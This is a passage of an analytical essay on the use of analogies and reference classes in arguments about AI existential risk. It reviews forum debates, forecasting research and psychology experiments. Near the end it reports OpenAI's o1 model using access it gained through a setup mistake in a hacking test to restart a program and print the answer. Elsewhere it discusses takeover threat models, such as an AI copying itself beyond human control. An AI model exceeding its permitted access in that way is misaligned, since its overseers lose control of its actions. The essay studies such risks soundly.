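- They can serve as examples from a set of similar cases, to estimate how often something happens.

He thinks the first two are fine as long as nobody treats them as arguments. An example from a set of cases can support a forecast, but only weakly until someone has looked for all the relevant cases, including the inconvenient ones. People disagree about which cases are relevant. He concludes that we should largely stop relying on analogies and make detailed arguments about AI itself. He later added a note saying that he does not oppose every use of analogies.

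The point about plausibility supports most of this conclusion by itself. Even if listeners never mistook a comparison for a model, someone who had shown only that misalignment is possible would still have to argue that it is likely.

### Barnett's own picture of AI

In his post, Barnett also writes that AIs will be "born directly into our society" and that people will deliberately shape them to fill "human-shaped holes" in the world. He expects AIs to be everywhere, working with people and offering friendship to hundreds of millions of them. He also expects progress to be gradual, and regulation to increase as AI has larger effects.

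Thane Ruthenis, a commenter who takes the risk seriously, replied that this was an analogy too, because Barnett had implicitly described AIs as children. Spending a lot of time with parents and neighbours usually helps a child grow up well, so a reader with children in mind finds it reassuring that AIs will be everywhere and always talking to us. Ruthenis argued that the same facts would be alarming if the paragraph had opened by describing incomprehensible alien minds that had learned from an internet full of material on manipulating people. Ruthenis considered a hidden analogy worse than an open one because readers may mistake it for a technical argument, whereas if someone openly says that AI is like a child, everyone can see which comparison to dispute.

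Barnett answered that he had been open about what he was doing. He had introduced the passage as his own picture, for comparison with other people's, and after this exchange he added a paragraph stating that it was "not an argument". He thought the picture of AIs as aliens was misleading in just as many ways.

Barnett has the better case on whether he contradicted himself. His post accepts analogies used to convey how someone sees something, and he had said he was using his that way. But labelling an analogy does not answer the complaint about its effect on readers. If, as Barnett argues, comparisons plant false pictures whatever the speaker intends, labelled ones can too. Ruthenis's alternative opening in effect turns one of Dennett's knobs by changing a detail of the analogy. This shows that the number of AIs and the time they spend with people are reassuring only if one already believes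 that the AIs mean well.

Ruthenis is only partly right that an open analogy shows its assumptions. It shows what AI is being compared to, but a listener still has to guess which features of that thing the speaker has in mind, as Barnett's list for the word "alien" shows. Barnett's passage also contains claims that don't depend on the comparison to children. For example, he expects customers to demand AI they can trust, which would give companies a reason to build it. One could argue about AI directly by disputing whether customers can tell trustworthy AI from AI that only seems trustworthy.

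Ruthenis then asked for a message about AI risk without analogies that was still short and vivid enough for the general public. Barnett did not supply one, saying that his narrow point about analogies did not require it. Ruthenis agreed that people may criticise something without offering a replacement, but doubted that such a message was possible. This doubt does not refute Barnett's objection, because an argument can be sound without being short or vivid. Still, most people will never read a long technical case, so an analogy may be the only explanation of AI risk that reaches them.

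### Several metaphors instead of one

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, raises a different objection in a post called "Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them". He uses metaphors in his teaching and research, and calls them potentially valuable as intuition pumps. Alan Turing, for example, arrived at the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by thinking about a person doing calculations. But Barak argues that no single metaphor captures everything essential about AI, and that people should be careful not to read too much into any of them. Unlike Barnett's objection, this one would apply even to an apt comparison if people used it for every question about AI.

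Using several analogies might help, and Cotra and Wiblin tried about half a dozen. Besides the octopus and the chimpanzee, they discussed aliens who have announced a visit without revealing their motives. They also discussed a city of alien minds, since a company that has trained one AI can run many copies of it. When Wiblin asked whether people had ever built anything else they did not understand, Cotra suggested the economy. She added that corporations often pursue things the people in them do not particularly want.

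The economy was the most useful of these analogies because it led Wiblin and Cotra, within a few minutes, to the speed of change, which is one of the candidate cruxes. Wiblin pointed out that people do not expect the economy to wreck them suddenly, and asked why they should expect it of AI. Cotra replied that some people do worry about the economy, but that we understand it better than we understand AI and that it has moved much more slowly. Although the analogy seemed to favour the sceptic, it led them to a point they would probably have missed if they had stopped at the chimpanzee.

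But a collection of metaphors can also mislead. The octopus suggests that AI will be strange, the chimpanzee that it will be violent and the city that it will be numerous. A listener may well combine these traits, though the metaphors give no evidence about whether a single AI would have all three. Cotra herself called analogies "really leaky". She thought it important to debate the broad picture, but expected most of the solid progress to come from experiments on AI systems.

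### Whether comparisons sway people unnoticed

Psychologists have tested something close to Barnett's claim about listeners, though mostly on other subjects. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short report on rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Everyone read the same statistics, but one version described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and the other as a virus infecting it. About three-quarters of those who read about a beast wanted more policing and punishment, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest preferred social reforms, such as reducing poverty and improving schools.

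When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked participants which part of the crime report had influenced them most, nearly all pointed to the crime figures, and only about 3 per cent mentioned the metaphor. In another experiment, the two versions of the report differed by a single word. Enforcement was favoured by 71 per cent of those who read that crime was a "beast" and 54 per cent of those who read that it was a "virus". The metaphor made no difference when it came at the end of the report, so it seems to have worked by changing how people read the facts that followed it.

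Gerard Steen, Gudrun Reijnierse and Christian Burgers did not find the effect in four experiments, published in 2014, that included a version of the report with no metaphor. In two of the experiments, they also asked people for their preferences beforehand. Reading about crime made people keener on enforcement, whichever version they read. Thibodeau and Boroditsky argued in 2015 that public opinion on crime had shifted since their original study and that the materials needed updating. They ran two new experiments with updated materials and found the effect again. This is some support for the effect, but a replication by a different team would be stronger evidence.

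These experiments suggest that a metaphor can sway people without their knowledge, though not reliably. Even when it did, it moved fewer than one in five people between two reasonable policies for a city none of them had heard of. That is a much smaller effect than making people believe a detailed false picture. People who have thought about a subject for longer presumably have more to base their views on than one word, and the forecasters who spent eight weeks discussing AI risk barely changed their estimates in response to anything. If the finding about placement is right, a speaker who wants to explain without swaying anyone should give the argument before the chimpanzee analogy.

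There is less evidence about AI itself. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *From Tools to Thieves* (2025), asked Americans for their own metaphors for AI and collected about 12,000 answers over a year. The metaphors correlated with how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. But someone may call AI a thief because they already distrust it, so the survey cannot show that the metaphor came first. Trust in today's products is also not the same as an estimate of existential risk.

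A direct test of Barnett's claim would give one group of readers the chimpanzee analogy, another the golden retriever analogy and a third no animal analogy. All three groups would then read the same plain account of how developers train AI. Each reader would estimate how likely a superintelligence is to have goals its makers did not intend, and say what influenced their estimate. If the first group gave higher estimates than the second but attributed them to the account of training, Barnett would be right about those readers.

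## Arguments over which past cases AI belongs with (reference-class tennis)

Barnett accepts analogies when they serve as examples from a set of similar cases, which forecasters call a reference class. AI resembles many things, and the classes it might belong to lead to very different forecasts. A sceptic of AI risk can group warnings about AI with failed prophecies of a new world, while someone who believes in the risk can group AI itself with newcomers that drove weaker species to extinction. People call the argument reference-class tennis when each side offers the class that favours its conclusion and neither can settle which one applies.

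### Why past cases often beat detailed plans

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky distinguished two ways of forecasting. A forecaster taking the inside view works from the details of the case, such as a plan and its steps, while one taking the outside view sets those details aside and relies on how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo blamed the inside view for over-optimistic forecasts in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993).

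Their best-known example is a project Kahneman worked on in 1976 to write a course on judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, he asked everyone to write down how much longer it would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, an expert on curriculum development, what had happened to comparable teams from that stage on. The expert said that about 40 per cent had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. He had known the other teams' record all along, but nobody had used it until Kahneman asked. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

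Experiments have found the same pattern in smaller tasks. *Inside/Outside View*, a reference page on LessWrong, summarises two by the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues. In one, students who had to picture where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while students who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, so imagining the details made the forecasts worse without speeding up the shopping. In the other, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked how early they had finished similar tasks in the past, the average answer was also one day before the deadline.

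Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, explained why the method works so well for predicting when a student will finish an essay. The next essay is like another ball drawn from a barrel that has already produced many similar ones. Whatever delayed the student before will probably do so again, even if you don't know what it was. Planners of large building projects also use the method. *The outside view*, an online chapter, gives the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail railway as examples. In the simplest version, a planner uses the average cost overrun of earlier projects, without adjustment, as the forecast for the new one.

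There is no sample of superintelligences to generalize from. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson have disagreed since at least 2005 about whether the outside view, which makes forecasts from past cases, is still better when those cases are few and unlike one another.

### From a mailing list to the blog debate of 2008

Yudkowsky (2005) argued in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a post to the futurist mailing list Extropy, that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to allow an outside view. An outside view needs past cases that are nearly independent and come from the same process. He thought people usually choose an analogy after deciding what they want it to show, and that nobody could say when AI would arrive.

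Hanson replied that useful comparisons do not need such strict conditions. He proposed collecting all the cases in which someone predicted an event and said nothing like it had ever happened, then working out how often the predicted events occurred and how long they took. The proposal is clever because it uses the claim that AI is unlike anything else as a reason to put AI in a class.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what this class would show when he chose it. He asked why Hanson had not used predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no list of the cases, so whoever compiled one would have to decide what counted, and would probably remember the cases that suited their view. In a true outside view, he said, you can look up what happened the last dozen times someone tried much the same thing.

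These are good reasons to distrust a reference class that one side of an argument has put together, but they do not rule out Hanson's idea. Someone with no stake in the result could set the rules for inclusion before looking up the outcomes. The study would still provide no evidence about how AI works, but the record of people who make bold predictions is relevant to how much to trust the next such prediction.

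Yudkowsky's *The Outside View's Domain* (June 2008) turned the dispute into a dialogue. His Plato argues that because waking follows sleep, life must follow death, and accuses anyone who points out a difference of making excuses, like a software manager whose project is late. The other speaker, Phaecrinon, asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns down and stays out. Plato finds it self-evident that life is a cycle. Phaecrinon says that neither can then make progress by telling the other to take the outside view. If they argued about what happens inside a living thing, they would at least be discussing the same question, and evidence might eventually settle it.

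One of the good replies Yudkowsky gave Plato is that we trust engineers' detailed calculations because such calculations have often worked before, which is itself an outside view. Plato also gets the last word, saying that two people who argue about inner workings may find it easier to agree, but on something foolish, and that even a poor outside view could be more reliable. A crux that both sides can discuss is more useful than a dispute over whether an analogy fits, but an argument that is easy to discuss isn't necessarily accurate.

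The two men returned to the subject that November on the blog they shared. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *The First World Takeover* that nobody could have foreseen life by extending the trends of a lifeless universe. When the first self-copying molecule appeared, only someone who worked out the consequences of copying with errors could have predicted birds and bees. He admitted that he probably would not have managed it either, so the example also counts against confident inside views.

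Hanson replied the same day in "Abstraction, Not Analogy". He disliked the choice Yudkowsky had offered, in posts such as "Surface Analogies and Deep Causes", between superficial likenesses and reasoning from inner workings. Every comparison ignores some details, he argued, and which details matter depends on the question. A hammer and a mask may share a texture and a balance of colours, which doesn't help you work out how hard the hammer would be to carry but does matter if you want to hang one of them on a wall. Hanson claimed that research on innovation and economic growth had identified the features that matter for machine minds, and that by those features their arrival would resemble the rise of humans, farming and industry.

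Yudkowsky answered the next day that to call human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI by one name is "very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He said you could predict that hemlock will kill Socrates by noting that it has killed other people, or by working out from Socrates's body chemistry what it would do to his nerves and muscles. He thought Hanson's choice of class already depended on an unstated theory of how these systems work, like the one behind the second prediction, and he wanted to discuss that theory. Hanson responded that thousands of researchers had tested his concepts over decades on systems that grow by accumulating knowledge.

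This exchange did lead to a question about AI. Earlier that month, Hanson had summarised Yudkowsky's argument as he understood it: a machine can rewrite all of its own code, which people cannot do with their brains, so its ability to improve itself might grow until one computer could take over the world within days. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing between making better products and making a better designer, which then improves itself further. Hanson pointed out that economists also study which innovations raise the rate of growth and which merely add to output. The resulting question, about speed and recovery, is whether AI's improvements to itself would raise its rate of progress and whether rivals would share in them. People can discuss it without deciding whether AI resembles farming.

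### The game gets its name

In January 2010, a LessWrong member called taw published "Reference class of the unclassreferenceable". In it, taw placed the singularity, meaning a sudden transformation of the world by superhuman AI, among "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and gave these a success rate of zero. Yudkowsky replied by putting taw's scepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, also with a success rate of zero, and told taw that it was "your move in the wonderful game of Reference Class Tennis". In the same discussion, he said that he did not believe in the game. He argued that choosing one of a hundred possible classes for a forecast 20 years ahead amounts to assuming the conclusion.

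The phrase therefore goes back at least to January 2010, though Yudkowsky had made the same complaint in the dialogue of 2008 and the email of 2005. Yudkowsky developed it that February by comparing taw's class with one of Hanson's and one of his own:

| | Reference class | Members | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| taw | Beliefs in a coming new world | Religious and other prophecies | Nothing much will happen |
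| Hanson | Sudden increases in the rate of growth | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | The whole economy will speed up enormously |
| Yudkowsky | Changes in what produces complex designs | The origin of life, the start of human design | Expecting things to go on roughly as before will look foolish |

Yudkowsky predicted that whichever reference class led to the correct forecast about AI, people would say afterwards that AI had turned out to be similar to that class and different from the others. We cannot tell in advance from the classes themselves which one it will be.

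Hanson's class is the most detailed of the three and shows both the attraction of the method and its weakness. These are the figures that Yudkowsky took from him:

| What grew | When it began | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | 34 million years |
| Human hunters | 2 million BC | 230,000 years |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years |
| Industrial economy | About 1730 | 58 years at first, later about 15 |

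Hanson extrapolated from this series that the next kind of growth would double the economy every week or two. That forecast is not reassuring, so an outside view does not always favour the sceptic. But one row of the table measures brain size, another the number of people and the last economic output. The table also has only four rows, and adding the invention of writing or removing animal brains would change the trend.

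Hanson had added that people who know a subject well like to show off their knowledge, and that we should expect to hear excuses for treating the next transition as an exception. Yudkowsky thought this discouraged people from considering further arguments. He said the experiments on homework were good grounds for asking about last time and then stopping, but not for stopping after looking at four transitions in the history of life. In the comments, Hanson called this unfair. He said that he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than most people, and that warning that some arguments tend to be weak is not the same as refusing to hear them. A reader agreed with him.

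Hanson then suggested that both sides set out the concepts they were relying on, what each concept leaves out, and how well it had worked for people who used it before. Yudkowsky suggested listing the events themselves, without a label such as "growth mode", and asking what we can learn from them about AI. People could easily do both. A sceptic who says AI is "just another technology" would have to name the technologies, say what made them controllable, and check whether AI has that feature too.

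### Yudkowsky's test for a real outside view

In a comment in 2021, Yudkowsky gave a rule for telling an outside view from an analogy. If the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, the reasoning is analogy. One way to write this is to let d(a, b) stand for how much two cases differ. For a class with members c₁, c₂ and so on, and a new case x, the reasoning is analogy if:

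average d(x, cᵢ) > average d(cᵢ, cⱼ), for i ≠ j

This year's Christmas shopping passes the test because it differs from last year's about as much as last year's did from the year before. Kahneman's course on judgement also passes, because it doesn't differ much more from a chemistry course than a chemistry course does from a history course. A superintelligence fails because it differs far more from a new type of engine than engines differ from one another, so a forecast based on the safety record of engines is an analogy. The analogy could still be a good one, but the forecaster can't cite the experiments on shopping and homework as support for it.

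The rule is hard to apply because someone has to decide which differences count, and the two sides already disagree about that. An AI is close to other computer programs in its materials and manufacture, but it may be closer to a person in what it can do. A class of very mixed cases also passes more easily, because its members already differ so much. Animal brains, farming and factories have so little in common that self-improving AI may differ from them no more than they differ from one another. Hanson's class might therefore pass while a more careful collection of similar cases fails. A mixed class usually supports only a vague forecast, so anyone who uses this rule should also look at how much the outcomes vary.

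One reader questioned whether the rule marks a difference in kind, since it also takes some judgement to treat this year as comparable to the last ten. You might have to decide, for example, whether to include the Christmases when you were a child. The reader's point was that this judgement is much easier than the one about AI, but of the same sort. That seems right to me only if "sort" covers both a safe assumption and a guess, and the difference between them is what matters in practice.

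### Can anyone refuse to play?

Yudkowsky later said that he could talk productively with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was more hopeful than he was about AI that only answers questions. They would describe a particular proposal and discuss how it would work, rather than argue over reference classes. A commenter called this just another way to win at reference-class tennis. In the commenter's view, it puts the subject in the class of things that people should reason about in detail, ignoring the record of similar cases, while pretending not to play. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic atheism is a religion and bald is a hair colour.

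He has a point, since saying that no past event closely resembles AI is not the same as offering one as a comparison. But arguing from inner workings is still a method, and it is fair to ask how often it has worked. Plato asked this in Yudkowsky's own dialogue, and Phaecrinon answered that without a precise understanding of the parts, the uncertainty is large, and only a very lopsided argument justifies even a tentative conclusion. Yudkowsky called this approach the weak inside view. It may support a prediction that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly, but not a date or a precise probability. Proponents who put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent need an argument that meets Phaecrinon's standard.

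Participants in taw's thread also tried to compare the two methods' records. One gave examples of long-range outside views that had worked. People repeatedly feared that the world was about to run out of coal, food or oil, while anyone who looked at earlier decades and expected growth to continue at 2 to 3 per cent was right. Voters often think one party has won power permanently, but it soon loses. Yudkowsky suspected these examples were selective and offered nuclear weapons, powered flight, the Moon landing and the internet as counterexamples. He thought people who reasoned about nuclear weapons before any had been built, such as the physicist Leo Szilard, had done better than those who ruled them out because none had existed before.

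The other participant was not persuaded, because flight and nuclear weapons had not changed the long-run rate of economic growth. The two were judging different predictions. An outside view based on growth rates predicted growth rates well but was no help in predicting whether cities would face a new kind of bomb. Neither list is a fair sample, since each man picked cases to make a point. Someone else in the thread proposed a proper collection of old long-range forecasts about science and technology, with their outcomes. That would have helped far more than further examples.

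The best evidence against inside views still comes from planning, where people have a motive to be hopeful and can easily overlook delays. An example from AI suggests that inside views can mislead outside planning too. Around the late 2010s, some people argued that computers had reached both the processing power and the intelligence of an insect, and that human-level AI would therefore follow soon after computers reached the power of a human brain. But Bostrom had written in 1998 that AI reached roughly insect level in the 1970s, and the roboticist Hans Moravec had thought around 1990 that it had only just reached that level. Experts had evidently been comparing AI to insects for decades without agreeing on when the two became equal.

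Someone who knew this history had good reason to discount the argument, but the conclusion held up better than the caution. AI has advanced much faster than most forecasters expected, and superforecasters, who tend to favour outside views, expected AI to succeed at the Mathematical Olympiad ten years later than it did. A record of bad arguments for a conclusion is a reason to give those arguments little weight, but only weak evidence that the conclusion is false.

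A recent essay on the Effective Altruism Forum makes the strongest current version of the complaint that proponents of the existential-risk argument dismiss every comparison by imagining a future system so capable that the comparison fails. If a sceptic says that rulers have kept control of unwilling populations for millennia, the proponent answers that slaves had human goals and limited power. If the sceptic says that humans do not single-mindedly pursue one goal, the proponent answers that a sufficiently intelligent system would. Since the system does not exist, proponents can imagine it differing from any past case in whatever way suits their argument. The essayist thinks this explains how well-informed people can look at the same facts and put the risk at 1 per cent or at 50.

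A reader replied that history is a good guide to how fast businesses will adopt AI, but a poor guide to whether AI will be able to do all mental work. Electricity and television never did all mental work, but nobody had a plausible account of how they might. This is a sensible way to divide the question, and it limits the essayist's complaint. Saying "AI is different" is an evasion if the proponent doesn't say how. But a proponent who says that slaves depended on the same food and sleep as their masters, whereas an AI can copy itself onto other computers, has named a specific difference. People can then examine whether AI systems can do this and whether anyone could stop them.

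### One name for many methods

Part of the confusion comes from the words. In June 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, published a post called "Taboo 'Outside View'" recommending that people stop using the term. He had once been enthusiastic about it. What changed his mind was hearing people use it for all sorts of things, including:

- extending a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
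- deferring to a survey of experts
- adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
- distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction

Kokotajlo found the term "inside view" just as loose, and one well-known model of when AI would arrive appeared on both his outside-view and inside-view lists. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses of "outside view" he came across involved a reference class. He worried that the other uses gained credibility from the success of reference classes in experiments. Someone who says that "on the outside view" an AI catastrophe is unlikely may have counted similar cases or may just find the idea weird. Kokotajlo did not object to any of these methods, but he wanted people to say which one they were using.

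A commenter who had rarely seen this confusion thought that saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view" would be enough to make clear that there is more than one. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic and predicted that people would switch to calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting". Kokotajlo thought this would still be an improvement, because it would prompt listeners to ask which reference class the speaker meant and why it was the best one.

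The same commenter offered forecasting tournaments as some evidence against taking reference-class tennis too seriously. Forecasters in these tournaments also have many classes to choose from for every political event, and no rule for choosing, yet good forecasters consistently do well. The commenter accepted that the freedom to choose may be far greater with AI. Tournament forecasters can also improve their choices because they learn the answers within months or a few years, but nobody can practise on superintelligence in this way.

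A comment on Barnett's post later put reference classes and analogies on one scale and offered four rules of thumb. First, people may use analogies freely, but should treat them as weaker evidence than a reference class or a model of how something works. Second, people playing reference-class tennis are using analogies, because a reference class is good to the extent that it is uncontroversial. Third, people may answer one analogy with another, but should soon turn to how each resembles AI. Fourth, a model is best, though exchanging analogies is often a good first step towards one.

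I would change the rule about controversial classes, because whether a class is controversial depends partly on who is discussing it. People who all expect catastrophe may not challenge the comparison with extinct species, and a determined opponent can dispute even a sound class. A better sign is whether people who disagree about the conclusion would choose the same class before they knew its result. The rules are otherwise more practical than Barnett's advice to largely give up analogies, since they cover what to do once someone has used one.

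### Turning a weight into a claim

A forecaster can use several reference classes and give each a weight, instead of choosing one. Suppose a sceptic and a proponent agree on three classes and on how often the cases in each ended in disaster, but disagree on how relevant each class is to AI. All the figures are invented.

| Reference class | Disaster rate | Sceptic's weight | Proponent's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
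| Prophecies of a new world | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Stronger species meeting weaker ones | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Dangerous new technologies | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

To get an estimate, each of them multiplies every rate by its weight and adds the results:

- Sceptic: 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.06
- Proponent: 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.32

One arrives at 6 per cent and the other at 32, although they accept exactly the same history. The weights carry the whole disagreement, and 25 of the 26 percentage points come from the weight on stronger species. More research into past cases would not help much. Even the zero matters less than it seems. If all of 100 prophecies had failed, a standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule, would put the chance for the next one at 1 in 102. Using that figure would raise the sceptic's estimate only to about 7 per cent. (Prophecies of human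 extinction are a special case. Their record would be perfect failure however high the risk had been, because nobody would be left to record a success.)

To make progress, the two have to ask what a weight means. The sceptic's 0.1 can stand for the probability that AI will be like a stronger species in the respects that made such meetings dangerous. The stronger species could do far more than the weaker one, and it wanted things that the weaker one needed. For AI, those are the claims about capability and goals. Suppose that both people give the capability claim a probability of 0.8. The weights then imply the following probabilities for the goals claim:

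- Sceptic: 0.1 ÷ 0.8 = 0.125
- Proponent: 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75

The sceptic and the proponent now disagree about how likely a very capable AI is to have goals its makers did not intend. If the sceptic accepted the proponent's weight of 0.75 and split the rest between the other two classes in the same proportions as before, the sceptic's estimate would rise from 6 per cent to about 30 per cent.

Another sceptic could reach the same weight of 0.1 by assigning a probability of 0.125 to capability and 0.8 to goals. This sceptic thinks superintelligence is unlikely but would expect it to be dangerous. Both sceptics would say that AI is not much like a stronger species. A proponent who heard only this would not know whether to discuss training or the limits of computing with either of them, and would need the two probabilities separately to find the crux.

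The same method works for the other rows. A sceptic who gives a high weight to prophecies is claiming that the case for AI risk is no better founded than earlier predictions of doom, and should say which step in the argument resembles them. The weight on dangerous technologies depends largely on whether people will be able to correct mistakes with AI, as they did with aircraft and medicines. If someone can't translate a weight into a claim about AI or about the people making predictions, it probably expresses little more than a general feeling about the subject.

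### An experiment with structured analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested a more careful way to use analogies in *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007). They gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts and asked what the parties would decide. For each conflict, the experts listed similar past cases, rated how similar each one was, and matched each case's outcome to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. The researchers, not the experts, then used a fixed rule to derive the forecast.

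These forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time. Experts who used only their own judgement were right 32 per cent of the time, and guessing would have scored 28 per cent. Accuracy rose to 60 per cent among experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working together did not make experts more accurate.

The result supports the use of analogies, because comparing the conflicts beat unaided judgement even though they were not drawn from a single population. The procedure also addresses part of Yudkowsky's 2005 complaint, since an expert who has to list several cases and rate them all has less freedom to pick the one that suits a conclusion, particularly if someone else turns the ratings into a forecast. Proponents and sceptics could do the same with AI and, where their ratings differed, ask which feature explained the disagreement.

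The accuracy figures are harder to apply to superintelligence. Green and Armstrong's experts chose from a few possible decisions by people, whose motives other people understand fairly well, and the researchers knew what had actually happened. The rise to 60 per cent came from experts who had lived through something similar. No expert has lived through anything similar to superintelligence, and even an honest list of past cases might not include one that is close enough.

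## The defence that analogies illustrate arguments

Green and Armstrong's experts used past cases as evidence. Proponents of the case for AI risk often say that they use analogies for something more modest: their argument stands without the comparison, which only helps people to follow it. On this view, it is beside the point that an analogy proves nothing about AI. The defence combines four claims that need different kinds of support:

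- An analogy can explain an argument that stands without it.
- It can refute a universal claim by supplying a counterexample.
- It can prove that something is possible.
- It can locate a disagreement quickly, because a listener's objection shows which premise they reject.

Yudkowsky's clearest statement of this defence, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), is about refuting a single bad argument. The best general statements come from less prominent people in forum discussions, not from Yudkowsky, Soares or their MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger. For example, one commenter defended the comparison with human evolution by saying that it makes certain features of AI training easier to notice, after which you can forget evolution and think about AI directly.

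### Explaining an argument

One forum writer described trying to explain AI risk to their father, who concluded that giving powerful tools to people with different values was risky but hardly threatened humanity's existence. He had missed the point that the AI itself might have the harmful goal. It helped when the writer then said that if you are building a highway and there is an anthill in the way, you don't hate the ants, you just don't care about them.

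One can check whether an analogy only explains an argument by removing it and seeing whether the argument loses a premise. The writer's argument is that a powerful system could destroy people while pursuing some other goal, without any hostility towards them, and this argument is still complete without the ants. But if the father had asked why an AI would be indifferent to people, the anthill analogy would not have explained why, because it only shows what indifference looks like.

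An explanation is also unnecessary when people already understand the claim. Most people understand that AI might do more harm than good, so adding "like cigarettes" doesn't make the claim clearer and may start an argument about cigarettes.

Psychologists have measured how much a comparison helps people see a structure. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a puzzle about a doctor who wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to kill the tumour would also kill the healthy tissue in their path, while weaker rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

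Some students first read about a general who wanted to capture a fortress. Mines on every road would blow up a large force but not small groups, so he split up his army and sent the groups along different roads to arrive together. Other students read a version in which the general divided his troops the same way to put on an impressive parade. The table shows how many students found the solution, in full or in part. The last two rows come from a smaller experiment, in which 27 students memorised the attack story along with two irrelevant ones.

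| What students read | Told that a story might help? | Found the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No story | – | 8% |
| Parade story | Yes | 49% |
| Attack story | Yes | 76% |
| Attack story and two others | Yes | 92% |
| Attack story and two others | No | 20% |

Students could use the story easily once told it was relevant, but few noticed this for themselves. Holyoak and Koh (1987), in *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, summed up the typical results of Gick and Holyoak's 1980 and 1983 experiments: about 10 per cent of people found the solution without a story, 30 per cent with a story but no hint, and 75 per cent after a hint. Pedone (2001) gives similar figures.

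In 1983, Gick and Holyoak also found that two stories worked better than one. Their students read about the general and about a fire chief who had people throw buckets of water on a blaze from all sides, and then described what the stories had in common. In *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) showed that comparing the stories mattered. Without a hint, 47 per cent of students who compared them solved the puzzle, against 16 per cent of those who only read and summarised them. The figures fell to 11 and 10 per cent when half an hour of unrelated work came between the stories and the puzzle. According to Needham and Begg (1991), people who had read one story rarely applied its principle unprompted, even when the experimenter had spelled it out.

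These results support the claim that analogies can explain, as long as the speaker says how the comparison applies. Someone who hears about ants without that explanation may well miss the connection to AI.

The experiments also show a cost. Gick and Holyoak found that students who read the attack story proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 among students who read no story. One student said that he liked his first solution so much that it was hard to think of any others. In another experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves. Of those who suggested sending small groups one after another down a single road, 42 per cent went on to suggest spreading out the ray treatment over time, compared with 14 per cent of the rest. That would not work, since the rays would still affect the tumour and the healthy tissue equally. (The students had been asked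 to write down every idea, so they may not have believed in this one.)

Gick and Holyoak knew the right answer to the puzzle, so they could choose a story that led people to it. Nobody can choose an analogy for superintelligence this way, because nobody knows the right answer. An analogy can help people grasp an argument about AI and stop them from looking for alternatives even if the argument is wrong.

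### Refuting a universal claim

Cigarettes are a good counterexample to the claim that no technology does more harm than good. They are a technology, and a single exception refutes the claim. Someone who cites them does not have to show that AI resembles cigarettes in any way beyond being a technology.

But a case can only refute a claim that covers it. Suppose someone says that tools never act against their makers. A chimpanzee that attacks the person who raised it is not a counterexample, because it isn't a tool and nobody made it. It does refute the claim that a loving upbringing guarantees good behaviour.

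Yudkowsky's essay describes a better candidate, from a test of hacking ability in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program that had failed to start. A mistake in the test's setup gave o1 access to the system running the test, and o1 used this access to start a new copy of the program with a command that printed the answer. OpenAI had not planned for this, but o1 was still pursuing the task it had been given. Whether it acted "against" its makers depends on what the person making the claim meant by that word.

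The essay's main analogy answers people who say that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To let Earth have its usual sunlight, it would have to give up only 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or about one part in 2.2 billion. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is:

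4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ × $170,000,000,000 ≈ $77

Arnault would hardly miss $77, but that does not mean he will send it to you. Yudkowsky called this a "narrow analogy" and said he was not commenting on Arnault's generosity. Arnault could easily spend $77 on a cookie, but he would do so because he wanted it, not because he is rich.

Used this way, the analogy shows that having plenty is not enough to make someone give up a little, but not that a superintelligence would refuse to spare Earth, which depends on whether it cared about anyone living there. Yudkowsky accepts this, and treats whether developers could make a superintelligence care as a separate and longer argument.

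He uses horses in a similar way against the idea that people could always trade with a superintelligence. Comparative advantage is the economic principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, one country needs 26 hours of work to make 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and another needs 50. If the first trades extra buns for hot dogs, they need only 25 and 45 hours. Yet people sent horses to glue factories after cars arrived. The stronger side may gain from trade but gain more by taking the other side's land, and a worker's output may be worth less than the food that keeps the worker alive. The example doesn't disprove comparative advantage, but it does refute the claim that gains from trade always protect the weaker side.

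### How far an existence proof can move an estimate

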